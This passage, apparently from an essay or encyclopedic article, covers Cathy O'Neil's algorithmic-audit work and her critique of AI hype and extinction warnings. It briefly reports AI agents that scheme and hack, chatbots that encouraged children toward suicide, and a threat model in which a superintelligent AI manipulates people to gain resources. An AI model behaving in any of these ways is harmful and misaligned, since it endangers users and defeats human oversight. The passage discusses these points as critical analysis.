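| **Group A** | 80% of borrowers, at 6% | 20% of borrowers, at 12% | 7.2% |
| **Group B** | 40% of borrowers, at 6.5% | 60% of borrowers, at 12.5% | 10.1% |

The raw gap is 2.9 points, but within each credit score band group B pays only 0.5 points more. The other 2.4 points arise because more of group B is in the low band. If the limit is one point, the lender passes when adjusting for credit score is considered legitimate, and otherwise exceeds the limit by 1.9 points.

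In her book, O'Neil objects to credit scores mainly when employers and insurers use them. She told McGarrity and Moolla that the scores are correlated with race and largely measure "the chaos in your life", but also that they are a very direct proxy for whether someone will repay a loan. Her position is consistent, because a factor can be legitimate for one decision and not for another. But it means a lender can pass her test while group B still pays far more.

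ORCAA's *Explainable Fairness* (2022), a slide presentation, proposes a balancing test for such disputes, using credit scores in car insurance as the example. The auditor divides the share of variation in the outcome that credit scores explain by the share of variation in credit scores that race explains. If these shares were 6 and 12 percent, the ratio would be 0.5. A regulator would set a minimum for the ratio and a maximum for the link with race, both of which the slides leave blank.

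The choice of outcome also matters. For car insurance, ORCAA suggests the loss ratio, the amount an insurer pays out in claims divided by the premiums it collects. If one group pays $1,000 per person and receives $700 in claims, while another pays $1,500 and receives $900, the insurer keeps 30 percent of the first group's premiums and 40 percent of the second's, and has to explain the difference. If the second group received $1,050 instead, both ratios would be 70 percent and there would be no disparity to explain, although its members would still pay 50 percent more. Using the loss ratio therefore assumes that groups with higher claims should pay more, which is much of what O'Neil disputed when she wrote about careful drivers with bad credit.

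### Rentlogic and HireVue

Little of ORCAA's work for companies is public. One early client was Rentlogic, which graded New York apartment buildings from A to F using public records such as housing violations. After an audit in 2018, Rentlogic displayed ORCAA's seal of approval. The audit was fairly easy because anyone could look up the underlying records. The seal fits poorly with O'Neil's view that every audit depends on context, and with her memory of investors who trusted an AAA rating without asking what it was based on.

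The audit of HireVue, whose software assesses job applicants, was much more contentious. In April and May 2020, ORCAA examined its ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. Candidates answered questions on a webcam and played games, and the software scored them on eight qualities, such as adaptability. The highest-ranked went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, was struck by how many kinds of people the auditors sought out, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021).

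The audit led to at least one change. HireVue's software set aside about 5 percent of videos for a human to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. A major reason was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap in human scoring. ORCAA's report does not show whether the candidates received better or worse scores as a result.

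ORCAA concluded in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that the HireVue assessments it audited "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It noted that it had not audited the custom assessments that predict job performance, and that it had accepted HireVue's word that the promised fixes were under way. It checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would give, which does not establish that high scorers do the job well. ORCAA also warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

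HireVue (2021) quoted the audit's favourable conclusion in a press release and described the audited assessment as "a representative use case". The release also announced that the company had dropped facial analysis from new assessments. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, wrote an article for Fast Company accusing HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. He pointed out that older assessments still used facial analysis and that readers could download the report only after agreeing not to share it. Low (2021) reprinted the article in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*.

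HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that the company had mischaracterised anything. Zuloaga told The Markup that the press release had specified the scenario, that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case, and that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access. O'Neil said she could not comment. Engler was right on the main charge, because HireVue described as representative something that ORCAA had said might not be. He also believed that ORCAA had proposed a broader examination, but the report gives little support for that. If Zuloaga is correct about access, ORCAA chose not to examine the code and training data.

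Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, in which Engler developed his criticism, contrasts this with an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring company, by researchers at Northeastern University. They analysed source code and data for seven models, were paid before delivering results, and kept the right to publish. Pymetrics paid for that audit too, so a serious audit is possible even when the client pays. But an auditing firm that depends on such fees has a reason to avoid upsetting the next client, much as the credit rating agencies did before 2008.

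O'Neil proposes publishing auditing methods and code so that outsiders can check them. ORCAA has done this only in part. *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel, 2024), a law review article, describes ORCAA's fairness test, but ORCAA's website advertises its testing software, Pilot, as "proprietary, patent-pending". Published code would not have settled the HireVue dispute either, because ORCAA had relied on the company's documents and ran no tests of its own on the data. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, suggested to VentureBeat that the law should make companies disclose audit reports as they disclose financial statements. Such a law would have let everyone compare the press release with the report.

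### Audits required by law

O'Neil prefers to work for regulators rather than single companies. An auditor who sees only one firm can tell it to improve but cannot know whether it is better or worse than its competitors. A regulator can ask every company in an industry the same question, identify those that lag behind, and use the best performers to show the others what is possible. In her OECD note, she says an audit law should specify who must be audited and by whom, how often, what results are acceptable, and what happens to a company that fails.

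New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers only part of this list. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary, including impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.70. That is below the 0.8 that US federal guidelines treat as a warning of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool. O'Neil cited the law to the senators as one of several responses to algorithmic failures. ORCAA sells the audits that the law requires, which gives the firm an interest in such laws.

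Compliance appears to have been poor. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

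Colorado came closer to O'Neil's model with SB 21-169, a 2021 law against unfair discrimination by insurers that use big data and predictive algorithms. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted tests for life insurers, which would have to estimate applicants' race and compare outcomes. Unlike New York's law, the draft set a threshold. A statistically significant gap of five percentage points or more in approval rates would trigger further testing.

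In 2026 O'Neil welcomed two more state laws. She told SuperDataScience that Illinois had just passed one requiring audits, that Connecticut had recently acted as well, and that the new rules would take effect in 2027. She was unsure of the Illinois law's scope, saying that it perhaps covered AI systems but not all algorithms. This distinction matters to her because she counts simple questionnaires as algorithms too. Whitford (2026) reported in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* that American lawmakers were also proposing outside auditors for the most advanced AI models. O'Neil thinks it is impossible to comprehensively audit systems as broad as these.

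### Lawsuits and statistical harm

After Trump's re-election, ORCAA's private clients disappeared, since most had hired O'Neil because they feared regulators and lawsuits. Federal agencies also stopped working with her on these matters. Around then, a TikTok representative asked her, for the third time, to help defend the company against a claim that it had harmed young women. She refused because she thought the claim was true. She wanted to work for the plaintiffs, but people suing technology companies could seldom afford her. So she started a nonprofit, the ORCAA Collaborative Expert Assistance Network, or OCEAN, which offers free data analysis to their lawyers. Its cases include some brought by parents whose children killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

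These lawyers often face what O'Neil calls statistical harm, which is easier to prove for a group than for any one member. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a biased tool passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 times. If the tool had treated the women like the men, another 90 would have passed, but nobody can say which 90. Of the 790 women it rejected, 700 would have failed anyway, so the probability that any particular one was rejected because of bias is only about 11 percent. A civil court normally requires that a claim be more likely true than not, so each woman suing alone would lose. With data on all the applicants, an expert can show that the tool is biased and estimate what the employer owes the women as a group.

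Getting the data is the hard part, as the Brookings paper also observes. O'Neil tells lawyers which records to demand from the company. She now favours lawsuits over legislation because they move faster and lobbyists cannot influence a jury. She cites a 2026 verdict against social media companies over one girl's anxiety and depression. But lawsuits have the same weakness that bothered her in the payday-loan case. They come after the harm, and a settlement with one company does not require its competitors to measure anything.

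### Her influence on auditing

When O'Neil founded ORCAA, hardly anyone sold algorithmic audits. In 2021 Rumman Chowdhury, who had founded a rival firm, put the number of reputable auditing firms at 10 to 20. The consulting giants KPMG and Deloitte have since entered the market, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. O'Neil has advised state and federal agencies, and ORCAA was one of the first members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the government convened to develop ways of testing AI.

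O'Neil also reached a large audience by appearing in Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* (2020). The film centers on Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who found that facial-analysis software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who became an ORCAA affiliate, tested companies' products without permission and named the companies when they published the results. Because they needed no client, they avoided the conflict of interest in the HireVue audit, but outsiders can do this only with products they can test themselves.

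O'Neil popularised auditing more than she invented it. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) points out that American lenders had been checking their models for discrimination for decades before anyone spoke of algorithmic audits. Her contribution was to insist that auditors begin with the people a system might hurt, and to explain why in terms legislators could follow. In *Auditer l'IA*, Guillaud (2026) writes that audits have become the main instrument of AI regulation everywhere, and worries that they will become less effective as they become routine. O'Neil shares this concern. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* in May 2026, Frazier and O'Neil (2026) discussed how an audit can create a false sense of security, and O'Neil argued against reducing the work to a checklist.

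## Why O'Neil rejects AI hype and extinction warnings

O'Neil's audits start from harms that someone can measure, whereas the boldest claims about AI concern things that have not happened yet. Some enthusiasts look forward to a singularity, a supposed point at which technological progress, usually through self-improving AI, becomes fast enough to transform human existence. Others warn of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. O'Neil has rejected both the hope and the fear since at least 2017, although her reasons have shifted as the technology has improved.

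### Four kinds of futurist

Her fullest statement is the essay "Know Thy Futurist", which Boston Review published in 2017. She sorts people who speculate about the future by whether they believe in a singularity and whether they are worried:

| | Not worried | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| **Believe in a singularity** | The inventor Ray Kurzweil, seasteaders, rich men hoping to live forever | Eliezer Yudkowsky and readers of his website LessWrong, some effective altruists, Elon Musk |
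| **Do not** | Paid speakers and corporate futurists | O'Neil and other critics of algorithms |

Seasteaders want to build floating cities outside any government's control, and effective altruists try to work out where money does the most good. O'Neil was unsure where to place Musk, who seemed to her rich enough for the first group. She says her own group has "no money and not much influence" and is mostly women, gay men and people of colour.

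She had met the optimists in person when she spoke at TED that year. Audience members told her that big data would make them more productive, while the truckers and teachers she had interviewed for her book felt that algorithms were working against them. She told SuperDataScience that she saw a split in society that would only get bigger.

The essay claims that the average person would see "no difference" between a singularity and a world in which automated decisions already put them on the losing side. Someone stuck in a bad job, for example, would not care whether a superintelligent AI or the Starbucks scheduling system keeps them there.

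Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was appalled, and replied in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* that a singularity that goes badly will kill the average person along with everyone else, while one that goes well could end poverty and disease. He is plainly right. O'Neil's claim works only as a remark about power, which looks much the same to the person being judged however clever the machine is. Alexander also complained that she doesn't understand what a singularity is, because her examples include medical breakthroughs and transfusions of young blood. That is a little unfair, since she defines the term well enough before she starts mocking billionaires.

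The essay also makes four arguments against worrying about extinction: that present harms deserve priority, that the people who warn of extinction have interests and blind spots, that multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes is misleading, and that talk of extinction diverts attention. Some of these arguments could be right even if others are wrong.

### Present harms and future ones

O'Neil writes that "there is no need to imagine some hypothetical future of human suffering", because hiring tests and crime-risk scores already cause suffering. This is a good reason to act on those systems. It would justify ignoring extinction only if nobody could work on both problems, or if extinction were too unlikely to be worth working on, and she doesn't argue for either claim.

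Alexander compares her to someone who divides climate scientists into those who study flooded cities and those who study hurricanes, then declares the two groups enemies. He points to the Asilomar conference on AI, whose organisers worried mainly about superintelligence but gave plenty of time to algorithmic bias. He goes too far when he concludes that futurists from all four groups are allies or even the same people, since O'Neil isn't an ally of the others.

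Her auditing suggests a better argument than the one she makes. An auditor can measure a biased hiring tool, fix it and measure it again, but nobody can check in the same way whether research on future superintelligence is doing any good. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) repeats the usual reply that humanity probably gets only one chance with a superintelligent machine, so it can't wait for the measurements. That reply justifies some work in advance, but it doesn't establish how much or which work.

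### Judging the people who warn

O'Neil asks what people who promote AI or warn of extinction stand to gain, as she did in her quarrel with Nate Silver. She thinks rich optimists have an "I win" blind spot, the belief that a system that works for them must be good. She finds the believers who worry about AI sympathetic but naive about current human problems. She suggests that Musk may be warning about hostile machines so that he can later sell his services as a mediator.

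Alexander mainly objects that O'Neil judges the speakers and never argues about the future. Her essay gives no reason why a singularity might or might not happen, and a person's wealth, race or sex is no evidence of what machines will be able to do.

The blogger Benjamin Hoffman accepted that criticism but partly defended her. He noted that she is open about writing on motives and a political struggle over whose vision of the future wins. He argued that most people hear abstract arguments mainly from people building coalitions, so it makes sense for them to check who is talking. He added that even a prominent organisation founded out of concern about AI risk had announced a mission that almost every credible argument about AI risk counted against, so anyone who had predicted its behaviour from those arguments would have been badly wrong. But Hoffman also found this distrust sad, because it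 can be used to dismiss nearly any argument, and he agreed that someone has to examine the arguments themselves.

Hoffman's defence applies to trusting a person's word, and it matters less when anyone can check the reasons. The suspicion about money also fits some people much better than others. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that Yudkowsky has been publishing papers about AI destroying humanity since at least 2008, long before there was an AI boom to promote. Executives have more to gain, but Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. If a financial interest disqualifies a speaker, it would also disqualify O'Neil, whose firm sells audits for present harms.

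By 2026 she was less inclined to blame individuals. She told SuperDataScience that billionaires are products of a system where everyone agrees with them, and that technology leaders had read dystopian science fiction when they were young and thought it was cool. Her account may explain how sincere people come to hold strange beliefs, but it still does not show that the beliefs are false.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

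O'Neil's best target is a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which she is right to distrust. He calculates that lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by only 10⁻²⁰ does as much good as saving 10²⁰ lives, which implies that about 10⁴⁰ future lives are at stake. Even if the 10⁴⁰ figure were a trillion times too high, the same reduction would do as much good as saving 100 million lives. No charity that treats actual patients could match that, and almost no evidence could change the conclusion.

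But most warnings about AI don't depend on such numbers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 percent if AI reaches human level. With 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. If the researchers' estimate were a hundred times too high, the figure would still be 4 million.

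*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that roughly 40 percent of respondents in a large survey gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes, so the median was not the work of a few alarmists. These estimates are guesses, and machine learning experts have no record of predicting extinctions. The paper also reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety worried least. This could be because studying the subject makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to study it. O'Neil could fairly criticize the estimates, but in "Know Thy Futurist" she calls the probability small without saying how she knows.

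### Does doomsday talk divert attention?

O'Neil complains in the essay that most futurists are discussing "sci-fi fantasies" while algorithms sort people into winners and losers. Her clearest example is Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who had said that once a machine masters a game such as Go, people stop calling it AI and call it an algorithm. O'Neil saw this as a trick for never discussing what is already happening. She may be right, but LeCun is an odd example because he is well known for dismissing extinction warnings. The trick therefore can't depend on those warnings.

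Lennard (2026) made the charge more directly in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that CEOs who present AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption are asking the public to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news items about existential risks, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

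In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, rather than diverting concern from them. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But that result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and in the third and largest experiment the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

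So a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers stop caring about bias. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read the headlines. They cannot show what editors leave out after years of such coverage, which bills a legislature has time for or which research projects foundations fund. Attention could shift away from bias in any of those places without changing public opinion. *Big bang, low bar* notes that extinction risk was discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

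Swoboda and colleagues cite as evidence that California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples refute the idea that politicians talk only about doomsday, but they don't show what those politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned it. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. O'Neil's diversion claim remains unproven, and its simplest version, about public concern, is probably wrong.

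### Criminals instead of doomsday

O'Neil finally argued about the future itself in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (2026), nine years after "Know Thy Futurist". She describes doomsday stories in which people hand over their money, power grids and weapons to obedient AI agents, which then turn on them. She thinks this won't happen because agents already scheme, hack and make stupid mistakes, so nobody will trust them with these things.

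O'Neil instead fears that criminal gangs could use large numbers of AI agents to imitate customers' voices and empty bank accounts on a huge scale. She predicts that within two years, maybe sooner, banks will disconnect from the internet and people will have to withdraw cash in person. She guesses that power grids will have to disconnect too. This would be a disaster but not an existential one, since the world would recover, and she thinks people might even be better off.

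Swoboda and colleagues discuss this kind of argument, which relies on humans stopping the danger at some checkpoint. They accept that people can decide not to build a superintelligent machine, but they think that once one exists, it could use persuasion or manipulation to get what it needs without anyone knowingly providing it.

O'Neil's own evidence also counts against her. If agents can hack well enough to drive banks offline, they can take control of systems that nobody entrusted to them. Some companies evidently do trust them, since two days after the essay, in a post on the same page as mathbabe's *Oh look, banks are being hacked by AI*, she complained that Mastercard had joined Visa in letting AI agents shop for people. Disconnecting a system is not a complete defence either, as a reader named David Jao pointed out under the essay. The Stuxnet virus attacked Iranian uranium facilities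 that had no internet connection.

She is also wrong to suggest that people who warn of extinction overlook criminals. Swoboda and colleagues list misuse by malicious actors as one of the two main routes to catastrophe. The standard example is a person using AI to design a deadly pathogen. A human would do the physical work in that case, so O'Neil's reassurance that AI agents "don't have fists" doesn't address it.

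Her forecast about hacking has more early support than her argument about doomsday. Later that autumn she posted a Wall Street Journal report on AI attacks against banks. The report supports her fear of theft, but not yet her prediction that the banks will go offline.

### What AI could do by the end of 2026

O'Neil had not always credited AI with such skill. In early 2023 she wrote on mathbabe that people should neither celebrate nor fear ChatGPT. She explained that it had no "model for truth" and only produced phrases resembling its training text. Her example was Galactica, a program that Meta had trained on scientific papers and withdrew after it made things up. Galactica could imitate the jargon and authoritative tone, the easy part of a paper, but it would never "create new science".

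This described Galactica fairly, but it has not held as a limit on the technology. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026). In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (LessWrong, December 2026), Djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

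Mathematics suits these systems because a reader or a computer can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. The model can be unreliable in conversation and still discover something true. O'Neil has partly changed her mind. She reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt got her "VERY AGITATED" when he came on her podcast to discuss the future of mathematics. By September she was writing on mathbabe that AI was good at mathematics, good at "spewing bullshit" and best of all at hacking.

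She remained much more sceptical about AI doing ordinary work. In July 2026 SuperDataScience asked her whether AI might soon do anything that an expert can do remotely, from legal work to writing books. She said this was far beyond what she found plausible. She thought AI prose, music and emails were awful because the systems smooth out whatever is on the internet, which now includes their own output. She asks people whether an AI's glowing review would make them choose a restaurant, and assumes it would not. She is right about restaurant reviews, because an AI has not eaten the food and intelligence cannot make up for that.

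Many other jobs don't require a stomach. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

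The best agent still fell short on nearly six projects in ten, so full automation had not arrived, and the remaining projects may be harder. The index also leaves out much of what an employee does, such as working out over several months what a client really wants. But a sixteenfold rise in just over a year makes it hard to call full automation of digital work implausible, and O'Neil's complaint about bland prose is not a reason to expect the rise to stop.

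### Degraded jobs

O'Neil does expect AI to make jobs worse. She takes this idea from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a Marxist history of how managers took control of skilled work. The metalworkers Braverman describes once knew which blade to use and how to turn the metal, and their managers mostly asked whether they needed more supplies. Followers of the engineer Frederick Taylor then studied such workers, wrote down what they knew and divided it into simple steps. Once managers had this knowledge, they could hire less skilled people to feed sheets into a machine and pay them less.

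O'Neil considered rewriting Braverman's book for the age of AI. Companies now train models on what office workers and artists have made, and her interviewer mentioned that Meta planned to record its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements for the same purpose. She replied that her old hedge fund had logged keystrokes too, though only to catch spies. The one benefit she sees is that well-paid engineers may now side with truckers who have lived under surveillance for years.

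The evidence from mathematics and the Remote Labor Index doesn't contradict this theory, because neither measures what happens to the people doing the work. Her further claim that AI isn't really replacing workers is weaker. Degrading a job is often a step towards abolishing it, and O'Neil praises Braverman for explaining what happened to the rooms full of secretaries in old episodes of *Columbo*. She also says that companies have already replaced customer service staff with AI that works badly, because customers have no alternative. If she is right, AI's poor performance does little to protect jobs.

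O'Neil calls herself "kind of a techno optimist" about what technology can do, but a pessimist about the small group of executives who decide how to use it.

### *AI Skeptics*, chatbots and children

O'Neil gave up on a sequel to *Weapons of Math Destruction* because a book takes her about four years and would be out of date by the time it came out. She started a podcast instead. mathbabe's *New podcast!! AI Skeptics* (2026) announced it in January as a project of her nonprofit, OCEAN. She hosts the show with her colleague Jake Appel, and episodes run about half an hour. She says it is against the hype, not against AI, and that it covers what a system costs and how well it works.

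Not all the guests are fellow sceptics. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, explained why he was leaving his mathematics professorship to work on safety at OpenAI. His career does not fit the essay's description of worried believers as grown-up science fiction fans. In August, the economist Daron Acemoglu discussed his book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* in an episode that MIT's *AI Skeptics* (2026) also lists. His subject is close to O'Neil's question about who decides how a society uses its technology.

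The show's description in Rephonic's *AI Skeptics* includes "a special shout-out to the young", who the hosts think AI has treated worst. O'Neil told SuperDataScience that chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves are among the most terrifying algorithms, and OCEAN helps bereaved parents who are suing over these chatbots. She also worries about chatbots that are merely kind. She thinks social media made teenagers afraid of being shamed, and technology companies then offered them a companion that never judges. A 13-year-old who rehearses with a chatbot before inviting a friend to sleep over misses the practice that would make such things easier at 15.

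The people O'Neil argues with on panels say that this sort of rehearsal helps anxious children. She predicts that the data will prove them wrong when she gets hold of it. Her account is plausible, but she hasn't seen the data yet, and it will be hard to interpret. If heavy users have fewer friends, that may be because lonely children turn to chatbots. To tell which came first, she would need to follow the same children over time, or compare similar children with and without access to a chatbot.
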